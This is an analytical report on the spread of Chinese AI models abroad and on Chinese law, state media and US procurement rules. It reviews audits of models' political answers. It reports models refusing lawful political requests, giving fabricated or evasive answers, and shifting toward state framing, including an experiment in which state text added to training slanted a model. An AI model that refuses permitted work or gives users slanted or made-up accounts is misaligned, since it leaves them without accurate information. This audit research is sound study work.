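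The American assistants have far more users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app the same month. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India alone. At the pace of its best-publicised week, Kimi would need about two years to reach 100 million downloads worldwide, and some of those users would have stopped using it by then. Free subscriptions from American companies have presumably increased use in India, so the figures there may not be typical of the Global South.

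### The Kenyan cost comparison

Sentai Simons put the cost of his legal search tool at about $25,000 with a Chinese open model, compared with more than $1 million with Claude. In *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*, an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) adds that Simons customised the model with about a million legal documents and that the finished system takes up about 140 gigabytes.

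Simons made both cost estimates himself, and 张 gives no breakdown of them. The $25,000 figure may leave out unpaid work or machines the team already had. The $1 million estimate depends on how much text the tool would send to Claude, since Anthropic charges by the token.

Suppose Claude reads each of the million documents once and writes a summary. If a document has 10,000 tokens and a summary has 1,000, Claude reads 10 billion tokens and writes 1 billion. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so the bill would be roughly $75,000, with $50,000 for reading and $25,000 for writing. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, costs a fifth as much, or about $15,000. Simons would still have to pay for developing the tool.

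To reach $1 million with Opus, the tool would have to process the whole collection about 13 times. That could happen if it reread many documents for each search, or if Simons was counting several years of heavy use. His estimate may be right for the system he had in mind, but it doesn't mean that Claude generally costs 40 times as much for the same job. To compare the costs fairly, we would need to know the number of searches, the period and the accuracy required. Accuracy is particularly important in legal work, where a cheap system that misses the relevant judgment may cost its user more than it saves.

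Developers can also get this saving from open models that are not Chinese. Those who run Google's open-weight Gemma models, for example, pay no fee per token either. Munga reports that the developer of Sunflower, the Ugandan language system built on Qwen, has used Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who read little. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers but could choose differently if American companies offered something better.

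### Why developers choose Chinese models

Kenyan developers usually mention cost first. It is more pressing because Kenya has few of the specialised chips that run AI, so a model that needs less computing power is easier to install locally. Michael Michie, whose company EverseTech builds AI systems for businesses, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models. He also finds that these models use fewer tokens for some tasks.

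Language is another reason, as it was for Sunflower's developer, who compared Qwen with models from Meta and Google. If an open-weight model handles a language badly, developers can retrain it on a fairly small collection of local text. They can do less of this with a closed model.

Control of data matters most in hospitals, banks and government offices. Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, said in China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) that African teams can protect sensitive records by hosting open models locally. He also warned institutions to check the models for risks to that data. Some African developers told 张 that using an American commercial model was like renting a house, while using a Chinese open model was more like owning one. In Malaysia, the head of YTL AI Labs told The Wire China that open models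 are preferable because a company can control them itself.

Chinese companies also try to win over developers. Ahmet Acar, a former adviser at Amazon's cloud business, told 张 that joining some American AI companies' developer programmes involves a long review and that Chinese companies offer easier support. In Indonesia, Alibaba offered Juniarto free training and free tokens for Qwen through a programme for university staff and researchers.

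Xinhua, China Daily and Science and Technology Daily are Chinese state outlets with an interest in finding satisfied customers. But allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, cites the same reasons: low prices, downloadable weights and local languages. It adds that Chinese models do not end Africa's dependence on foreign technology.

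Officials tend to avoid choosing between Chinese and American technology. John Tanui, the principal secretary of Kenya's information and digital economy ministry, told 张 that African countries want to benefit from both. Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building AI infrastructure and education programmes. It includes no Chinese companies among them, even though Malaysian businesses use Chinese models. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told The Wire China that an official agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would draw unwelcome attention from Washington.

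Individual companies mix models in much the same way. Alteredverse, a Singapore company that creates virtual worlds, estimates that Alibaba's cloud servers cut its costs by 70 to 80 percent. Its engineers use Qwen for the characters because they think it gives them more personality than Meta's open models do, but prefer Anthropic's Claude Code for writing software.

### Does known censorship put users off?

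ChinaFile found little sign that censorship bothers DeepSeek enthusiasts. On a Reddit forum about DeepSeek, one user accused people who kept testing it with political questions of clogging the servers for everyone else. Others wrote that China's internal affairs were not their concern and that they just wanted a good product for less money. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told ChinaFile that people in other countries mostly don't care who developed a product. The Wire China also found less concern about censorship in Southeast Asia than among Western critics, and some people there considered American AI just as bad.

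This evidence probably misses people who rejected DeepSeek over censorship, since most people who post on a DeepSeek forum have already decided to use it. Ramp's economist saw American businesses try DeepSeek and leave, but he said they moved to cheap, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he didn't mention censorship. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek on government devices mainly over concerns about data and national security.

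At least one company, the American firm Perplexity, thought censorship would matter to its customers. Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, it published a version that it said it had modified to remove the censorship and pro-Beijing bias. It could do this because the model's weights were open. Open weights probably make censorship less of a deterrent, since a developer who dislikes a model's political answers can try to change them or choose a task where they never come up. A history teacher who relies on the official app can do neither. A better test of whether censorship deters users would offer people two assistants with the same price and abilities, tell them that one avoids certain political subjects, and see which they choose.

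### How much price explains

Price explains developers' choices much better than the general public's. Developers pay for every token or for the machines that run a model, and those who process a lot of text save a great deal by switching to a cheaper one. Christian Guntur Lebang, of the Jakarta think tank Lab45, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Claude better but will always pick the cheapest model. Companies like Alteredverse do pay for Claude, though, where they think it does better work.

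Students can use either DeepSeek or ChatGPT for homework for free, so a lower price can't explain why DeepSeek has 43 percent of the market in Russia but hardly any regular users among the Indonesian students Juniarto met. Restrictions on American services and the default settings on Chinese phones are better explanations. Huawei's partnerships may have done more to introduce ordinary Africans to DeepSeek than any subsidy for computing power.

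In most countries, Chinese models mainly reach developers, and the public uses them through the products those developers build. Those products may have many users, but few users are likely to ask about politics. Direct public use is concentrated in China and in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba, whose governments are already friendly to Beijing.

The models may also become more expensive to use. The Wire China reports that Alibaba has kept some of its latest Qwen models closed and charges a subscription for them, while MiniMax has released an open model under a licence that gives the company a share of particularly profitable uses. Developers can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they may have to pay for the next version or switch to another model.

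## How government rules get into a model's answers

A developer in Nairobi who builds on Qwen is using a family of models that Alibaba also offers to the public in China, where the law restricts what a chatbot may say. Rules like these can enter a model directly, when a government orders a company to train or filter its model to follow them. A government can also affect models from companies it doesn't control. If it publishes large amounts of text online giving its own account of politics, developers in other countries will collect that text and train on it.

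### What Chinese law requires

China's basic rules for chatbots are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. It also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. That last ban is broad enough to cover much accurate reporting. Article 7 requires providers to make their training data more truthful and objective. On a subject like Tiananmen, it's hard to see how a company could satisfy both articles.

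Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can require providers to explain where their training data came from and how staff labelled it. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content in its model's answers after release to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to comply.

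Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of July 2024 on how approval worked. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave safe answers, and submit another 5,000 to 10,000 that it would decline. About half of the questions to decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. Operators also had to cut off users who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day.

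The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also runs its own tests. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the Financial Times, describes officials testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with questions about Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects. Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help companies prepare. Both accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with the process, so the numbers are best read as approximate.

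### How companies comply

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out in detail what companies should do. It took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

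Chinese companies start by screening their training data. They take a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website or a dataset, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. They sample again after collecting the data, then filter all of it with keyword lists, classifiers or human checkers. Wikipedia's pages about the Tiananmen massacre are a tiny fraction of the site, so Wikipedia could pass the sampling test and lose only those pages in the filtering. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Chinese companies do train on foreign sites such as Wikipedia to stay competitive. The developers of ChatGLM, a leading Chinese model, have described how companies remove pages by keyword and by blacklist. A page that discusses 1989 without the listed words could still get through.

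In post-training, companies write questions that are likely to draw out forbidden content, train the model on approved answers and test it again. At least one reviewer must approve each item in this safety data. In the final test, at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 types of risk, not all of them political. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filtering. A company that follows the standard therefore has to change the model's weights, which are what foreign developers download, rather than just put a strict filter around an uncensored model.

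The standard also limits refusals. A model should decline questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and answer the rest. If companies follow this rule, their models will probably refuse less often and give more answers in approved wording. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

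Finally, companies add a filter to the finished product. Under guidance from February 2024, they were to collect thousands of sensitive keywords and questions and update the keywords every week, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Woo and ChinaFile both report that much of the censorship disappeared when researchers ran the models themselves, so companies seem to have relied heavily on these filters. Those models presumably predate the 2025 standard, and newer ones may have more of the rules built into their weights.

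### Enforcement and newer rules

The Cyberspace Administration enforces the rules partly through periodic campaigns. It told Xinhua, in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), that its latest campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and led to action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals are weak evidence about political censorship in chatbots, because the campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, and covered social media as well as AI services. The regulator also said that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training material and output.

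According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the regulator may take down a service if its provider skips the filing, particularly if the service has many users or produces illegal content. App stores also have to check that a service complies before they list it.

Since 2023 Chinese regulators have mostly added narrow rules for particular products, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels identifying them as machine-made. Rules for AI companions and other humanlike services followed in July 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a draft that required companies to train on datasets in line with official core values and traditional Chinese culture. Article 8 of the rules, as summarised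 by the law firm Latham & Watkins, bans content that violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The companion rules therefore extend political limits to conversations that may be quite personal.

### Do the rules follow a model abroad?

As written, Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. It exempts companies and researchers who develop a model without offering it to the public there. Under the Measures, a Chinese company could therefore offer Kenyans an assistant that discusses 1989 freely, though other Chinese laws might still apply to the company and its staff. Article 20 allows the authorities to block foreign services that reach mainland users.

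A company that sells in China and abroad has to decide whether to maintain two versions of its model. Switching off a keyword filter for foreign users costs little. A second set of weights is more expensive, because the company would have to repeat much of the post-training and testing with every update. The cheapest option is to train one model that meets China's rules, release it everywhere, and apply the filter only in China. Foreign users then get a model with the same post-training. That would explain why some Chinese models answer questions overseas that they might not answer at home, as Samm Sacks argues, and still favour Beijing in their answers.

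### State media as training data

A government can influence a model without any authority over its developer. In a 2026 Nature paper, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies, five of them about China, to trace how this happens.

The researchers first looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages that developers can use to train models. They compared its roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Of the CulturaX documents, 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of wording with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent.

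Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked official web addresses would still collect most of the text. Using the same search method, the researchers found twelve times as many matches in CulturaX for wording from the state articles as for wording from Chinese Wikipedia.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked how closely the completions matched the originals. The models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were very probably trained on the state text, but this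 alone doesn't show that it changed their answers to political questions.

Waight and colleagues tested this directly in the experiment that Fortune reported. They took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more documents. One copy got scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled papers on similar topics and dates, and a third got ordinary Chinese web pages. They asked each copy 144 questions about China and had GPT-4o judge the answers. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The effect was largest when the questions were in Chinese, though it also appeared in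 English.

Of the six studies, only this experiment shows that state text causes a slant, because the researchers controlled the training. The size of the effect in commercial models is much less certain, because the researchers trained Llama on the scripted articles last, and recent training examples tend to influence models more. Commercial developers also mix such articles with an enormous amount of other text.

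The researchers then put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each had come from. For 70 questions about China, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time on average. For 191 questions not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce. In a larger test with AI judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, with GPT-4o at 84.0 percent.

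To check whether the pattern affects ordinary users, the researchers repeated the test with 822 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The researchers varied only the language of the question, so these audits show that language changes the answer, but they can't show why. People who write in Chinese may be kinder to China than people who write in English, even without state pressure. However, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. State media that follow Beijing's foreign policy would explain this more easily than ordinary patriotism would.

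The last study went beyond China to cover 37 countries, each with at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries, in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its institutions and leaders compared with the English answers. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, but it is still a correlation, and countries with controlled media may differ in other ways that affect what people write online. The study also leaves out languages that many countries share, such as French and Arabic, so it provides little evidence about users in Senegal or Egypt.

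The researchers ran these tests between 2023 and early 2025, and Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies with current models on a companion website. Every current model they tested still answers more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom goes with more pro-government answers, with a correlation of −0.89. Newer models also complete many more of the state-media phrases, but they complete more of the ordinary web phrases too, so they may be memorising more of everything.

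An American assistant can therefore pass on Chinese state framing, especially to people who write in Chinese, without any subsidy from Beijing. Finding what a Chinese model adds requires comparing it with an American model in the same language. When Waight and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 percent of the questions. This figure shows that the difference is consistent but doesn't measure its size. Chinese law may not explain all of the difference, since DeepSeek may also have trained on more Chinese text. In the newer tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

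### Washington as a customer

On 23 July 2025, the day he ordered the AI export programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that a model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

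The exception gives companies considerable freedom, because a vendor can meet the neutrality rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A politically slanted model might therefore qualify if its maker is open about the slant. A Chinese provider, by contrast, can't meet Article 4 by disclosing that its model rejects socialist values.

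The order is one-sided about what counts as ideology. It singles out DEI, under which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and names no dogma of the right. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid these subjects, even when there is research on them to report. The White House budget office (OMB) left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle in its instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

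Under these instructions, every new contract for a language model must address the two principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its testing, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. From the last item, the agency could learn whether a vendor had altered its model to satisfy Beijing. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor pays for removing the model. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the instructions let vendors evaluate themselves and require little scrutiny of existing contracts.

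In October 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, adopted a softer contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 75 public comments over the summer, then removed a ban on embedding partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factually, but the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract templates, which each part of the department may adapt.

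None of these conditions applies to an American assistant sold to a Kenyan ministry or a student in Delhi. The order states that Washington should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The export programme has no test for political answers either, despite the AI Action Plan's call for American values. Trump did encourage all American companies to reject what he called Marxism in their technology and claimed that other countries didn't want "woke" AI either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

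An American company might still sell everyone the version it built for federal buyers, for the same reason that a Chinese company might release one model everywhere. But the American company is under less pressure to do so, because the federal government is one customer among many and the company can give it a separate system prompt without changing the weights.

### Law, purchasing conditions and company policy

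American companies make most of the decisions about how their assistants discuss politics, and outsiders often learn of these decisions only when something goes wrong. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. The executive order cites a very similar case, in which a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, as a reason for federal action. In May 2025 xAI said that an unauthorised change to its chatbot Grok had steered answers towards South African racial politics. No government had ordered the models' behaviour in either company's case.

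| | Who decides | Enforcement | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law | The central government and its regulators | Testing before release, then takedowns, suspension or prosecution | Laws and standards, but little about the tests of individual models |
| American purchasing conditions | The White House and federal agencies | Suspension, loss of the contract and removal costs | The order, instructions and contract clauses; vendors give their documents to the agency |
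| Company policy | The company's managers | The company's own training, filters and staff; pressure from customers | Whatever the company publishes, and what users or researchers discover |

A Chinese company that defies the regulator can lose its home market, while an American company that rejects a federal clause loses one customer and can keep selling the same model to everyone else. Companies have some say in both countries. Chinese developers helped write the 2025 standard, but they worked out how to apply official values that the law had already fixed. In the United States, critics got much of the language about ideology removed from a major purchasing clause. This supports Yaqiu Wang's point that Americans can contest their rules in public, though she was speaking of restrictions in general, and there is no such procedure for contesting company policies.

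Foreign users have no vote on any of these rules. If they use an assistant hosted by an American company, the company's policy affects them most, because it applies wherever the company sells unless local law requires something else. People noticed the Google and xAI changes because the results were conspicuous. A small shift in how an assistant describes a foreign election could go unnoticed unless someone had kept its earlier answers to compare.

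## What audits of Chinese models have found

China's content rules cover services offered in China, so researchers have to question Chinese models to find out what they will tell a student in Nairobi. Audits have consistently found that Chinese models avoid questions about Chinese politics, or slant their answers, far more often than American models do. The difference varies greatly with the model, the language and the kind of question. Researchers have done much less testing on the subjects a Kenyan is likely to raise.

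### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia that Beijing had blocked individually. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations, which gave about 14,500 answers in each language for most models. The article appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2026, but seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, are from 2025.

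BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22 percent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 percent, within the 6 to 10 percent range of OpenAI's models. But BaiChuan had fewer chances to be wrong because it answered only 40 percent of the time. If its 8 percent is a share of all responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of its actual answers were completely inaccurate.

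The wrong answers took three forms, which Pan and Xu call refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. One answer about internet censorship said the government manages the internet according to law but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In a fabrication, the model makes something up, such as an answer that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model that had never learned who Liu was might make the same mistake, so a fabrication doesn't prove deliberate censorship.

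Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but those who have never heard of Liu Xiaobo have no reason to doubt an answer that calls him a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users often ask such questions to test the system and learn little from the answer, while the people harmed are those who really want the information. On Chinese politics, many foreign users are probably in the second group.

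The censorship can also affect questions that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu checked two other explanations for their results. The first was that Chinese-language training text was the whole cause, in which case Chinese models should answer nearly as freely as American ones in English. Every model refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. To check whether Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious in general, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those questions.

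Deliberate restriction is therefore the most likely explanation, and it is what one would expect from China's Interim Measures. But Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't prove the law was the cause. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models from before the Measures took effect, refused least, though its academic origins might also explain that.

### Changing only the place names

Chinese and American models differ in many ways besides where their developers are located, which weakens any comparison between them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, then ran a better experiment. Their Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, all much newer than most of those Pan and Xu tested.

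In their first comparison, Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse more political requests in particular or more requests of every kind. They used requests that most people would want a model to refuse, matching 58 political ones, such as help with rigging an election or planning a coup, with 58 similarly harmful ones on other subjects, such as hacking. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 percent, a gap of 24.1 points. On the other requests, the figures were 100 and 94.3 percent, a gap of 5.7 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of general caution and leaves 18.4 points.

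The 18.4-point result comes from only eight models. Liu and colleagues tested how easily chance could produce it by relabelling the models. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight to call Chinese, and about 17 of them (24 percent) give a result at least as large as the real one. That p-value of 0.243 is far above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

The result also depends on two American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 20.7 percent of the political requests, and GPT-4o refused 60.3 percent. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 88.8 percent on average, the same as the Chinese models. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the 18.4-point result falls to −0.9 points.

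In the better experiment, Liu and colleagues compared how each model responded to requests that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They wrote 216 requests, in sets of three, in which an ordinary citizen wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity. In one set, the citizen wants help with a sit-in over campus speech rules in Chongqing and Changsha, in Boston and Denver, or in two invented towns. When asked in English, the Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in foreign countries and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places.

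This 62-point gap between China and foreign countries is much stronger evidence than the 18.4-point figure. General caution can't explain it, because a model that was merely cautious would be just as cautious about Boston. The choice of models also matters less, since all four Chinese models showed the gap, from 38 points for Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. Human coders who checked a sample of the responses found a similar difference. The experiment doesn't show what caused the difference, which could be the law, the training text or the companies' own caution.

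American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9 percent of requests set there and none set in other real countries. Perhaps their training makes them careful about activities that could get a user arrested.

For foreign users, the 24 percent refusal rate for requests about foreign countries matters more than the gap. Much of it comes from Doubao, which refused 61 percent of these requests, while the other three Chinese models refused 11 to 13 percent. The foreign settings were mostly rich democracies such as France, Canada and Japan, so refusal rates might differ for requests about Nairobi or Jakarta.

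Half of the requests were for help organising other people, and the rest were for help with a solitary task such as writing an opinion article. The Chinese models also refused organising requests more often, at 59.7 percent compared with 32.6 percent for solitary tasks. This was true even when the activity supported the government, where they refused 53.7 percent of organising requests and 23.6 percent of solitary ones. When the activity was purely social, organising raised the refusal rate by only about 8 points.

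Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors had a similar priority, tolerating a good deal of criticism but removing posts that could help people act together. The models fit this pattern only partly. DeepSeek refused about as often whether or not the request involved organising, and the four models together refused 42 percent of requests for writing that only criticised a policy. The models could generally distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to label the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four labelled critical writing as not organising 95 percent of the time.

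In Chinese, organising raised refusals by about as much as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries was smaller, at about 18 points, partly because the models often gave hedged or partial help instead of refusing. Such answers made up 23 percent of the political responses in Chinese and 2 percent in English. If they count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widens to 32 points.

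### Tests by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluates AI models for the U.S. Commerce Department. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The ratio doesn't show how often either group of models repeated such narratives.

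CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, as high as for the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested, but only 7 percent in English. CAISI also found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

CAISI has a reason to emphasise bad news about Chinese models, because it belongs to a rival government and sits within the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's low figures for Kimi in English, Spanish and Arabic are easier to trust because they don't support his case. An article in Just Security describes CAISI's reports as finding "deep ideological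 alignment" with the Communist Party. For Kimi K2 Thinking, that description fits the Chinese-language results much better than the English ones.

The Kimi figures, last updated in January 2026, appear to be CAISI's most recent on political content. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship, as congressman Khanna (2026) reminded the Commerce Department in a letter. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general capabilities, hacking and safeguards against misuse, and does not test political answers. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 also seems to focus mainly on capabilities.

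### True claims that Beijing dislikes

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on political content. The researchers work for pattrn.ai, a company that tracks state information campaigns, and they mainly wanted to see whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. A model could score well just by avoiding politics, so they added two control tests.

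One control used 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other used 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The researchers requested a post about each claim in four ways, always in English, and another model judged whether the post kept the claim at full strength. The table gives the percentage of posts that did for seven of the 19 models.

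| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

Some drop is to be expected, because a massacre is a more sensitive subject than the Olympics, and OpenAI's models dropped by 12 to 18 points. True claims that embarrass another government would have been a better control, because they would separate sensitivity about China from sensitivity about atrocities. Still, DeepSeek and Kimi dropped by 55 to 78 points, which is too much to explain by the sensitivity of the subject alone.

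GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, dropped only 7 points. It was also one of the models most likely to promote claims from state propaganda, and 76 percent of its posts on those claims kept them at full strength. It may simply write most of what people ask for.

Two kinds of censorship contributed to Kimi's drop. A content filter on Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests, and Kimi fulfilled only about a third of those that got past it.

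### Questions about other countries

All of these audits mainly examine models' answers about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tests whether the slant spreads to other subjects. CEIAS used OpenRouter to ask DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 the same 40 questions about Taiwan and 36 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, corruption and the treatment of minorities. CEIAS asked them first in English and then in Mandarin.

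Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far material about China had displaced the country the question was about. When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, for instance, Kimi soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. In the English test, 551 of 5,760 answers, or just under 10 percent, scored 2 or 3. About two-thirds of these were almost entirely off the original subject.

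The topic of a question affected the models' answers much more than the country it asked about. Questions about food, geography and education got normal answers, while questions about human rights or political opposition often drew official Chinese phrases such as "non-interference in internal affairs". When answering in English about how a country treats its opposition, Kimi failed to give a normal answer 69 percent of the time, and DeepSeek 19 percent. A Kenyan who asks about the opposition in Kenya could therefore get a statement of Chinese foreign policy without mentioning China.

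CEIAS thinks China's regulations are the cause. Companies have to prove that their models can recognise sensitive topics, and a model that has learned to treat "human rights" as sensitive may respond the same way whichever country the question is about. This is plausible, but CEIAS tested no American models and could not see how the companies trained the Chinese ones.

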